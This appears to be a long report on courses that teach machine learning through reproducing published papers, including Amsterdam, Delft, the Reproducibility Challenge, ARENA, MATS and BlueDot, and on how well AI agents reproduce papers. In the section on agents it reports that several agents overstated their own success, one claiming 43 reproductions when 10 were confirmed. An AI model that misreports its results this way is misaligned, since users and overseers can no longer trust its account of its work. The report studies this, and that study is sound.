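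## Courses in which students reproduce published papers

Several universities now teach machine learning partly by having students reproduce published papers, and teachers at Amsterdam and Delft have published the fullest accounts of how they do it. Students who reproduce a result at least see whether they get the same number, whereas a trainee on a shadow committee can object that a result looks fragile but seldom finds out whether it is.

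### What reproduction makes a student notice

Papers leave out details that a student needs to write the code. To rebuild the probe that Burns and colleagues used, for example, a student has to choose which part of the model to take activations from, how to word the prompts, how many times to restart the training and which of the resulting probes to report. A reader can skip these details, but the code won't run until each one is specified. The student looks for them in the text, then the appendix, then the authors' code. If a detail isn't there, the student has to guess, then try other values to see whether the result depends on the guess.

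A paper may also differ from its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had AI agents compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agents could retrieve released code for 87 of the papers, and in these they found 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most were cases where code was missing or did something different from what the paper describes.

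A student also has to decide which number would support the paper's claim. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 papers to build a test for AI agents. For each paper, they looked for the experiment that needed the fewest resources but would still establish the central claim. One paper claims that a new method improves a way of adapting an image-recognition model to new tasks, and they chose the new method's accuracy on one set of images, 79.42%. That number alone can't show an improvement, so a student would also have to reproduce the older method's score.

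A class that checks only whether it can reproduce a paper's published scores can miss that a simpler method does better. Slides from the ICAI Summer School (2025) describe a survey of 18 neural recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. The researchers could reproduce only seven of the 18 papers, and simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, outperformed six of those seven.

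When a student's results differ from the published ones, the student has to explain why. The paper may be wrong, the student's code may have a bug, or the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. Repeating the run with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) shows how much the score varies by chance. Reproducing an easier number from the same paper, such as the baseline, helps check the student's code.

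How much of this a student has to do depends on the kind of reproduction. UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *Using Reproducibility in Machine Learning Education*, a plan for teaching materials, lists several kinds in order of effort. The right-hand column below gives the main thing a student could learn about the paper from each kind.

| What the student does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code and trained model on the same test | Whether the released files produce the published score |
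| Trains the model again with the authors' code and settings | Whether the score came from a lucky training run |
| Searches for new settings | Whether the result needs the authors' particular settings |
| Tests parts of the code separately | Bugs, and steps that differ from the paper's description |
| Writes the method from scratch | Choices that the paper leaves out |
| Designs new experiments | Whether the method works for the reason the authors give |

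Farquhar and colleagues questioned what the probes' accuracy meant, an objection that belongs in the bottom row. A course that stops at the first or second row teaches students to run software but may teach them little about reading papers critically.

### The Amsterdam and Delft courses

*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic et al., 2021) describes the Amsterdam course, which covers these four topics in AI. Students answer four set questions about a paper and discuss it with one another, and an instructor dissects it for the class. This lets them compare their reading with an expert's while they still remember the paper, which Raffel's students had wanted to do more often. The main work is a group project in which students reproduce an algorithm from a leading AI conference and write a report.

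In the second year of the University of Amsterdam's FACT-AI course, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual international event, and its reviewers accepted nine. The course was still compulsory when it ran for the third time, for four weeks full-time in January 2022, according to the university's *Successful FACT-AI course leads to student awards* (2022).

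Delft's deep learning course spreads the work over eight weeks at about 13 hours a week. According to *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020), the teachers collected papers from university staff and made sure that the data were available, the computing demands were reasonable, and it was clear which table or figure to reproduce. Students could also propose a paper. Making the table or figure clear in advance saves time, but it means students don't have to decide which result supports the claim. A teacher could have them make that decision by asking each group to defend the choice of table or figure before writing any code.

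Groups of two to four students wrote up their work as blog posts on a public website built by Yildiz and colleagues. Yildiz and colleagues argue that the quality standards of formal venues discourage small but useful reproductions, so their site accepts partial ones. A group could rerun existing code, try a new dataset, or test how sensitive a result is to *hyperparameters*, settings that researchers fix before training. The site held 57 reproductions of 24 papers at the time. About 40% reported success and about 40% reported failure. The projects continued in much the same form in 2021–22, when van Engelenburg (2022) supervised some of the groups.

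Students in a deep learning class at Northeastern were told to reproduce one result without looking at the paper's code, though they could use a smaller dataset and build on other people's code (Hand, 2024, *Project Planning*). Without the paper's code, students have to work out for themselves the choices the paper leaves out. In Leiden University's *Seminar Advances in Deep Learning*, reproducing a recent paper counts toward the final grade.

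Students on a bachelor's course at the University of Siegen published their reproductions as technical reports in 2025. Two groups separately tested a claim that the ranking of recommender systems changes over time. Both confirmed it, using different numbers of datasets and algorithms, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Whether students become better readers

Joeran Beel, who wrote up the Siegen projects, argues that this detective work sharpens critical reading far more than a lecture could. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements.

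At Delft, 43 students answered an anonymous survey after their projects. Most reported learning something new about the scientific process, and their answers suggested that they had become more critical of published results. Yildiz and colleagues conclude that reproduction promotes a critical mindset, though they call their results preliminary.

The students answered only once, so they had to estimate from memory how much they had changed. The survey didn't compare them with students who had spent those 100 hours on something else, and it didn't test anyone's reading. Those who replied may have been the more enthusiastic students. If all 57 reproductions came from groups of at least two, at least 114 students took part, and fewer than 40% of them answered.

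Becoming "more critical" could also mean becoming more suspicious. A student whose reproduction fails may conclude that the paper is wrong, when the fault is often the student's. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 20% of published results are wrong. A student group fails to reproduce 90% of the wrong results, but also 30% of the correct ones because of bugs and missing details. The overall failure rate is then 42%, close to Delft's. The probability that a result is wrong, given that one group failed to reproduce it, is

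$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

After one failed reproduction, the result is still more likely to be right than wrong. If a second group fails independently, the probability that the result is wrong rises to 0.162/0.234, or about 69%. But the failures aren't independent if both groups guessed the same missing setting wrongly, so the groups need to compare their code as well as their scores.

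A failure rate of 30% on correct results may be low for beginners. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, a failure rate of 36% across both correct and incorrect results. A course meant to build discernment should therefore assign some papers that are known to reproduce, and mark students on how well they explain a failure.

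The nine accepted reports from Amsterdam are firmer evidence because outside reviewers judged them. They show that master's students can produce publishable reproductions within a short course. But the reviewers assessed each group's finished report, which can be good largely because a teaching assistant spotted a bug, the paper was easy to reproduce, or one strong programmer did most of the work. Nobody knows how well the same students could read a paper before the course.

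Basheer and colleagues' randomised trial of learning by doing was about medical research, but a machine learning course could run a similar trial by having a random half of the class start the reproduction project a month after the rest. Just before the later half started, all the students would judge a mix of sound and altered papers. Some of the papers should use methods that no group had reproduced.

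### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau launched the challenge at ICLR in 2018. According to *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of this year's edition, the first three editions invited people to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. The announcement describes these editions as an especially valuable exercise for early-career researchers, and names the Amsterdam course as one that built its whole curriculum around the challenge.

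The organisers then gradually raised the standard. Early reports went to ReScience, a journal for reproductions in computational science. In 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal in the field. The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. The challenge now considers only papers that TMLR has accepted.

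The organisers think the best submissions go beyond repeating a result by testing a claim in new settings, finding its limits and adding something the original authors didn't know. They still welcome failures to reproduce a result, provided the report carefully explains what the researchers tried.

This is better science, but it makes the challenge harder to use as a class exercise. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers from around the world, to be presented in Sydney on December 10. The Amsterdam course alone had nine accepted papers in its second year. The totals are hard to compare because the number of submissions differed, but a typical student group can no longer expect to have its paper accepted.

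TMLR's review can also end long after the course does. A group that finished a project in January 2026 and submitted it promptly might have waited until September for a decision. Even excellent comments would arrive after most of the group had moved on. Students aiming for publication may also hurry past an unexplained gap between their results and the paper's to reach an extension that reviewers will find interesting.

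A teacher can keep the old exercise and make submission optional. Delft's blog posts and Siegen's technical reports gave students a public audience without that requirement. The accepted papers are also useful reading. Four of the 16 deal with interpretability, the study of how models work internally and a large part of safety research. In two of those four, separate teams reproduced the same paper, on a type of network that researchers hope to understand directly from its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A class could read the original, write down which findings they expect to hold up, and then compare the two reproductions.

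Iversen and colleagues won the best paper award, and they used AI agents to do the checking. That raises the question of how much of this work students still need to do.

### How well AI agents reproduce papers

Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent AI models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, which tests the easiest kind of reproduction, rerunning released code that is known to work. Their own test is harder because it uses papers in whatever state the authors left them. An agent gets the paper, any released files, a target result and limited computing time. It has to install the software, fix what breaks, run the experiment and come within a set tolerance of the published number.

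| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| No trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

(The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on files that weren't openly available.)

These rates understate what AI can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money and ran each of their four agents only once per paper. The newest results for coding alone are much stronger. In FrontierCS 2, released by Berkeley researchers in December 2026, agents receive a paper's code with its main contribution deleted and have five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*).

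The test leaves the surrounding code in place, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the whole experiment. Even a frontier model often fails when it has to do that. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on a benchmark called PaperBenchX, fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, according to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位. The benchmark covers scientific papers generally, including physical simulations, so the rate for machine learning papers could be quite different. According to the article, a reproduction can also match a paper's number while using a wrong physical model or a simulation that hasn't settled.

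Larger exercises have tried to check every claim in a paper. SAI, an organisation co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. It completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 机器之心.

The other 97 papers may still be correct. Common problems included missing files, broken software and public models that had gone offline, any of which can stop someone from checking a sound result. Cost was another obstacle, as the median full reproduction cost about $8,900.

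Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers over 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51%, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a case in which the code minimised a different loss from the one in the theory. But some of the claimed falsifications were wrong, since agents, like students, can blame a paper for their own mistakes. Separate teams also got conflicting results on 242 papers.

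### What is left for the student

In the 400 runs that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, the agents' most common mistake was to rebuild the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 runs. Agents also judged their own work badly. They reported success in 128 runs, but an audit confirmed only 73 reproductions. One agent reported 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, while another reported 19 and had 27 confirmed. A student who accepts an agent's summary is therefore relying on claims they haven't checked, much like someone who reads only a paper's abstract.

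AI is also taking over much of the work of checking. The auditor in that study was a language model, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human graders. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies that Iversen and colleagues' system had reported and judged only two to be incorrect. In economics, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI models could find in papers that evaluate policies. The share rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months. The 99% applies to papers with a single error and doesn't count false alarms, but courses still shouldn't assume that AI will stay bad at criticism.

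Someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on the code and data for 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. A reader who treated every discrepancy as a refutation would have to reject most of these articles. To tell a rounding error in an appendix from a mistake that reverses the conclusion, a student has to know what the paper claims and how the evidence is supposed to support it. Models can help with this too, but a student who can't follow the reasoning can't tell whether to trust their answers.

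This suggests moving the student's effort to before and after the agent runs. Beforehand, the student would write down the claim, the number that would support it, the baseline it has to beat and how large a gap would count as a failure. The student would also list every setting that the paper leaves out. Otherwise the agent will choose those settings without comment, and the student won't learn that they were missing.

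The instructions for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide to the event that Abid describes, would make a good template for the report. They require a separate page of evidence for each major claim and the label "toy" on any small-scale run, so that nobody mistakes it for a full reproduction.

Afterwards, the student would read the logs to confirm that the agent ran the right experiment, and then explain any gap. An agent makes this easier in one respect, because a student who suspects that a result depends on a missing setting can have the agent try five values overnight. Coding and debugging each variation by hand might have taken the rest of the project. Programs such as ARENA also use reproduction exercises to teach engineering, which is a separate reason to have learners write some of the code themselves.

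The cost is manageable if the class chooses carefully which result to reproduce. The attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost about $12 each because they were limited to one inexpensive result per paper. Finding the cheapest experiment that would still support a paper's main claim is also a good reading exercise, and students can do it before they spend anything on computing.

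## What ARENA, MATS and research groups do and report

Participants in ARENA's courses also reproduce published results, but with much more help than the students at Amsterdam and Delft. ARENA 8.0 ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. It began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and language model evaluations. In the last week, participants did a capstone project alongside careers talks and conversations with alumni.

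### Exercises built from papers

On a teaching day, participants hear a lecture and then work in pairs through coding exercises, with teaching assistants on hand. ARENA assigns the pairs using software that takes into account participants' daily feedback on earlier partners. In the interpretability week, participants reproduce results from well-known papers. One paper explains how a language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John".

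According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a course author writes such exercises by first reproducing the paper and working to understand it, then turning that work into tasks for learners. So the course author, not the learner, discovers what the paper left out. Lovkush Agarwal, who has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, writes in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the exercises typically have one correct answer and come with code to check it. Participants mostly use the hyperparameters provided because they have no time to look for better ones.

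This is an efficient way to learn how a method works, and knowing the methods seems to be part of what makes experts good critics. But someone writing exercises can hardly use a result they failed to reproduce, so participants will mostly see results that hold up and get little practice at noticing ones that don't.

The evaluations week comes closer to critical reading because participants have to design a test of a model and decide what its score would show. Some of the 8.0 participants asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. They also felt that these exercises gave them less immediate feedback, so they had the least feedback on the work that required the most judgment. This is hard to avoid because code can't check whether an evaluation measures the right thing.

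### What ARENA's surveys measure

All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 rated their own skills at the start and end of the course. The published results cover many technical skills, such as building a small language model, but not the skill of judging a paper. The table compares the cohort with ARENA 6.0 (September–October 2025) and ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026). A *circuit* is a group of components inside a model that together carry out a task.

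| Average self-rating out of 10, before and after | 6.0 (27 people) | 7.0 (29 people) | 8.0 (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.2 to 8.7 | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

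(For interpretability in the 8.0 cohort, ARENA gives 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in the detailed results.)

People consistently leave ARENA feeling more capable, and they probably learn something in five weeks of full-time work, but their self-ratings are not a reliable measure of how much. In the Berlin course for peer reviewers, students' self-ratings rose more than three times as much as editors' ratings of their reviews. Participants in ARENA's 8.0 cohort rated their confidence in designing evaluations at 8.1 on average, although some of them wanted to know what makes an evaluation good.

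ARENA is aware of response shift, in which people's standards change as they learn. Some 6.0 participants said that they had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge when they first rated themselves, so the ratings might understate their progress. For the next two cohorts, ARENA therefore asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. The 7.0 participants were split about equally between saying their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. Most of the 8.0 participants thought their ratings had been broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and only two said they had overestimated. If the 8.0 participants are right, their figures overstate the average gain. ARENA could learn more by asking participants at the end to rate their starting level again, as a number.

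Comparing cohorts is also risky. The 8.0 participants started with lower self-ratings than the 7.0 group in reinforcement learning and evaluations, although 12 of the 26 had or were pursuing a doctorate, compared with seven of the 29. ARENA attributes this to doctoral researchers from other fields being especially conscious of what they didn't know. That is plausible, but it would mean the ratings depend on modesty as well as skill. The 7.0 cohort also enjoyed the course the most, at 9.7 out of 10, and finished with the highest self-ratings in all three subjects. Either better teaching or a more cheerful group could explain both results.

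Participants in 8.0 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than learning faster.

### Reading and mentoring at MATS

MATS teaches mainly through a research project. MATS (2026) advises people to reconsider applying if they mostly want a structured curriculum with clear assignments. It now runs three fellowships a year, and its latest ten-week cohort finished on December 4, as scheduled in MATS's announcement.

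Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and further contact by message, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, two or three hours a week isn't uncommon, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. One mentor's default, listed on MATS's *Summer 2026* page, was an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and with whatever is holding the project up.

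There appear to be no published examples of how MATS mentors comment on a fellow's reading of a paper, or counts of how often they do. Mentors may well give such feedback every week, for example that a baseline is too weak. The fullest account of the program's teaching, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, is now almost three years old. It covers the winter of 2023–24, when 63 fellows worked with mentors and the median fellow communicated with theirs for two hours a week.

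That winter, 30 people also did a month of remote training with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. They held reading groups on four papers, including *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, and watched Nanda do research live. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose ten of them for the main program based mostly on that work. A trainee from an earlier round, Itamar Pres, praised the "paper critiques" and said that the training had sharpened his scepticism and given him more confidence in his intuitions. This single testimonial, which MATS chose to publish, is the most direct public evidence of a MATS mentor teaching critical reading.

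The written assignments concerned the fellows' own plans. Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan, which MATS alumni marked out of 100. They gave up to 20 points for the risk it addressed, 40 for how the research would reduce that risk, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median score was 76. A good plan may depend on having judged earlier papers well, but the alumni did not score this separately.

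MATS also ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, each with a reading list. The median fellow went to four, and about half would have preferred fewer. Many wanted stronger facilitation. One fellow suggested more technical readings that people might not make the effort to understand without a group to push them. That is a good argument for a journal club, but the organisers planned to make the discussions less central. They would switch from opt-out to opt-in, so that the discussions didn't take up the time of people unlikely to benefit.

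Fellows rated themselves before and after the program on four scales:

| Self-rated skill | Average rise (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Technical skill in their own area | 1.53 |
| Understanding of major safety organisations' research agendas | 1.93 |
| Research taste | 1.35 |
| Explaining how their work would reduce risk | 1.25 |

"Research taste" is the closest of these to critical reading. MATS defines it broadly enough to include deciding which assumptions to test, but the survey asked how well fellows could change the direction of their own research without help. A fellow could do that well and still trust other people's results too much.

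Mentors rated the fellows on the same four scales. ARENA's surveys have no equivalent. The mentors' average ratings were between 6.9 and 7.4, and they tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves. But mentors gave ratings only once, halfway through, so these can't show improvement. They had also chosen these fellows from a large pool of applicants and may have been inclined to think well of them. Asking mentors to rate fellows in the first fortnight and again at the end would be an easy improvement, although mentors would probably expect to see progress.

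### Mentors' written advice and journal clubs

Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, has also written advice for people without a mentor. In September 2025 he advised newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, writing code from the start, and then to learn by doing research. He suggested beginning with throwaway projects of one to five days, such as reproducing and extending a paper, before moving on to sprints of a week or two. He warned against spending months reading papers before running an experiment, a mistake he considers common among academics.

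He recommends skimming most papers but reading at least one carefully and in full. The reader should write a summary and be able to explain what problem the paper addresses and why it exists. This resembles Keshav's three passes.

Much of the rest of Nanda's advice is about doubting one's own results. He tells researchers to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it, and to be more suspicious of a result the more exciting it is. He also sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback on running and debugging an experiment takes minutes or hours. Feedback on judging whether results support a conclusion takes days, and feedback on spotting subtle cases where they don't takes weeks. If he is right, a course lasting a few weeks can teach people to run experiments much more easily than it can teach them to judge evidence. This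 is an experienced mentor's opinion, though, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Safety research groups publish very little about their journal clubs. There appears to be no public account of how a group chooses papers, who leads the discussion, or whether anyone checks that members' judgment improves. The medical trials are therefore the best guide to what these clubs achieve.

Some of the teaching probably happens over meals. ARENA is based at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by many safety researchers, and participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunches and dinners. One enjoyed hearing people's "hot takes", and another valued learning what others seemed to think was important. Newcomers can pick up useful doubts about a well-known paper this way, but they can also adopt a verdict without hearing the reasons for it and feel well informed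 about a paper they haven't read.

People without such company can practise with published reviews. Career advice for newcomers to safety research includes an exercise of predicting in writing what reviewers will criticise in a conference paper, then checking the real reviews on the public site OpenReview. Reviewers miss problems and make unfair objections, so readers should recheck the paper when their predictions don't match the reviews.

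### Where participants go next

ARENA and MATS both report what people do after the program. At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, as did most of the eight people with confirmed offers at the end of ARENA 5.0. Six more of the 8.0 participants were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA. Those two are better evidence that the program affects careers, but their opportunities may have come from people they met there rather than from what they learned.

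MATS, which has supported more than 500 researchers since 2021, says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. To measure how much MATS contributed, we would need to know what the same people would have done without it. If, hypothetically, 60% would have worked in the field anyway, MATS would account for only 20 of the 80 percentage points.

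Many of them might well have done so. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Of those accepted, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% said they would have done it with a different mentor. ARENA is more selective. It used a coding test and interviews to choose 35 people from about 570 applicants for its 8.0 course, and eight of the participants had already worked or done research in AI safety.

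James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, wrote in reply to Agarwal that his team had compared applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and found that attending made a difference. The two groups should be similar, so this comparison removes much of the effect of selection. The analysis is unpublished, and Hindmarch acknowledged that having ARENA on a CV could explain the difference even if the course taught nothing.

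Even if a program were proven to help people's careers, that would be weak evidence that it taught critical reading. Employers also care about programming skill, publications and personal recommendations. A person can get a job in AI safety without being very good at finding flaws in papers, and some very good critics may work elsewhere. A reading test would be more informative, though ARENA would have to pool results from several cohorts to get a clear answer.

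### The proposal to replace exercises with research sprints

Agarwal, a research manager at MATS when he wrote his proposal, thinks ARENA teaches the wrong skills. In his experience, safety researchers struggle because they lack practice in designing experiments, choosing what to investigate and setting up the computing, rather than because they don't know the material in the exercises. He would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations, and training models to show a behaviour researchers want to study. Participants would spend the fourth on a topic of their choice or on contributing to open-source software. An optional week before the sprints would cover research tools, project management and collaboration.

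Applicants would learn the main ideas of the existing exercises in advance and take an automated test on them. MATS fellows could mentor the sprints, which would give them practice at supervising. Agarwal expects many of the projects to fail and says this is normal in research.

He also argues that ARENA works largely as a signal of talent. At least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of the course run in Oxford, went on to highly selective fellowships. He suspects they would very likely have got in without it, and questions how much ARENA's extra three weeks add. These cases don't settle whether ARENA is mainly a signal, because they are just as consistent with two weeks of training being enough to help people a lot.

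A commenter called sturb, who had done both ARENA and MATS, largely agreed. Sturb found the exercises excellent, but said that solving them had not led to noticeably better research and that the most valuable material would fit into a week. Sturb gained confidence, friendships and exposure to other researchers from ARENA. Sturb thinks the hard parts of research are taste, experimental design and asking the right questions, and that AI coding agents are making technical skills less important. Sturb also pointed out that studies have found that skills transfer very poorly from one area to another. This is a fair objection to the exercises, but it applies to sprints too, since a week on interpretability may not help someone judge a paper about evaluations.

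Other replies questioned whether the plan would work. Hindmarch welcomed more research sprints but thought they would need at least as much staff support as the exercises. He expected sprints to be more effective for people who already knew the material, and doubted that enough applicants would get through it alone. One commenter calculated that somebody doing one set of exercises a fortnight would need most of a year to qualify. Agarwal replied that people could get most of the value without finishing every exercise, and said he had taught some days of the course after only skimming the exercises. Another commenter predicted that participants would be rusty and would need projects of 20 to 30 hours with very specific goals, which would leave room only for quick exploration. If so, the organisers would again be making the decisions that Agarwal wants participants to practise.

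Lester, who has helped run ARBOx, would offer sprints after a course like ARENA rather than in place of it. ARBOx participants rated how much it helped their technical skills at 9.15 out of 10, much higher than its value as a signal. Those with more research experience found it no less useful. Lester acknowledged that such self-reports can mislead, and his team was following up with participants after six months.

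Agarwal and Hindmarch agreed that the central question is what people would learn from four weeks of sprints compared with four weeks of exercises, and that this is hard to measure. Agarwal admitted that he hadn't really justified his answer beyond citing Nanda's advice. The strongest reply to him is that even Nanda sends beginners to ARENA's exercises before they start their own projects, so his advice supports doing both, in that order.

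### Whether mentored research teaches critical reading better

Nobody in the debate about producing researchers discussed reading papers, but Agarwal's main argument applies to reading too. Participants doing an exercise are told which result matters and whether they have reproduced it. Fellows with their own project have to decide which papers to rely on, and they can lose weeks to a bad choice. Their position is similar to that of the theorist in Bazerman's study, who read a paper critically because he was thinking of using its method.

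A mentor can also supply knowledge that isn't in the paper. Nanda often sees newcomers take up lines of research that look promising in the published literature but that he thinks have run their course. One of his examples is the long series of papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. Each paper may be sound, so reading it closely wouldn't reveal that the approach had disappointed people who once had high hopes for it.

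Research also gives people the experience of being wrong. A fellow who has announced an exciting result and then traced it to a bug or a baseline they forgot to tune should find it easier to imagine the same mistake in someone else's paper. Participants seldom have this experience with exercises they know will work.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. A ten-week project may require a fellow to read only a few papers closely, all on one subject. Mentors have limited time and will naturally spend it on what to do next. In the trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, new reviewers with mentors did no better than those without, though the trial was small and the mentoring was light.

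Having a stake in a result can also make a reader less critical. Someone who has spent six weeks building on a paper has reason to hope that it is right. Criticizing the paper may be even harder if the reader's mentor wrote it. Rocket and colleagues observe that fellows are sometimes reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors help decide who can continue in the program.

Mentored research probably teaches people to judge papers close to their own project better than exercises do. The case for mentored research is weaker for papers on other topics, where a broad course like ARENA at least introduces the methods. No study has compared the two. Comparing ARENA participants with MATS fellows would be misleading, because MATS looks for people with research experience and some fellows have already done ARENA.

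ARENA and MATS could teach critical reading more directly with small changes. ARENA could include an exercise in which the code works but the paper's conclusion doesn't follow. Burns and colleagues' probe would be a good choice, because participants could see it work and then repeat Farquhar and colleagues' test with random words. Before hearing their mentor's opinion, MATS fellows could write a page on the main paper they plan to build on, saying what it establishes and what would change their minds. The mentor will usually know the paper already, so commenting on the page might take half an hour.

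## Reading-and-discussion courses on AI safety

Many newcomers first discuss safety research in a reading-and-discussion course, which takes far less time than ARENA or MATS. BlueDot's technical course includes six two-hour video calls, held over six days or six weeks. Participants prepare for each call and discuss in a small group with a facilitator.

The format began as a fix for an AI safety discussion group in Cambridge, England, which in 2020 mixed people who knew the field well with people who had no background in it. Keen newcomers stopped coming, and the well-informed members learned little. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, then put together a curriculum that introduced the field step by step, and ten leaders of local groups tried it in early 2021.

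That summer, 168 participants and 28 facilitators took part in an online version. Each week for seven weeks, groups of about five read for around two hours and then met for an hour and a half. Facilitators could attend a one-hour training workshop. Only four of them had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in the field. BlueDot now promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion in its technical course.

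Dewi Erwan, who organised the 2021 seminar, later built BlueDot. It runs four courses, on AI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact (2026), other groups can reuse its reading lists, discussion documents and facilitator training without asking permission.

### Variations on the format

Some groups use an existing curriculum with few changes. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, which runs until December 22, follows BlueDot's curriculum. Its 12 participants meet in person for three hours on Tuesday evenings.

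MIT AI Alignment, a student group, assigns no work outside the weekly meetings of *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), so participants do any reading there. Nobody can arrive unprepared, and everyone has the text fresh in mind. But a meeting only has time for a short text or an extract, and the spring program covered both interpretability and evaluations in a single week.

Lens Academy's introductory course spends six weeks mainly on one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A participant describes the routine in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. After each chapter, readers write down everything they remember without looking back. They then say what confused them, which claims they doubted and what assumptions they noticed, before answering questions about the argument. Asking every reader each week which claims they doubted is a simple way to prompt the evaluation that most students in the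 rat study never attempted. The participant found that the routine changed how they read, but this is one enthusiastic person's account.

### What a facilitator does

In *How I facilitate* (August 2026), which BlueDot Impact published for new facilitators, Chris Strahle describes his routine. Two days before a session, he reminds participants to do the reading and asks which exercise each of them is preparing, so they don't all choose the same one. He copies interesting quotes and open questions into a shared document and encourages participants to add theirs. He also writes his own answers to the exercises, because it is easier to challenge people's answers when he has one to compare them with.

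Participants keep their cameras on and raise a virtual hand to speak, and Strahle sometimes calls first on someone who hasn't spoken yet. When a person has talked for a minute or two, he raises his own hand to signal that they have about 30 seconds left. If they continue, he summarizes their point and moves to the next speaker. He visits the breakout rooms with his microphone off and stays longest where the discussion is interesting. The session has timers, but he lets a good discussion run over.

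Strahle used to let unprepared participants listen in silence. He found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again, so he now asks them to reschedule. This should improve discussions, but it also selects for the most diligent participants, which will make the results of any survey of them look better.

At the end of the session, participants divide up the next week's exercises, and Strahle asks for anonymous feedback. Afterwards he refines his own answers. Using the exercises in the session matters because many participants in the 2021 seminar skipped them when facilitators never asked about them.

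Most of this routine ensures that everyone has read something and gets a chance to speak. The prepared answer is the part most relevant to critical reading, because a facilitator who has already worked out a paper's weak point will notice if the group misses it. But it can do harm if the facilitator steers everyone towards it and ends the discussion there. Strahle puts the word "correct" in quotation marks when he recommends writing one. BlueDot Impact's facilitator training also includes a reading on questioning techniques, listed in *Unit 2*.

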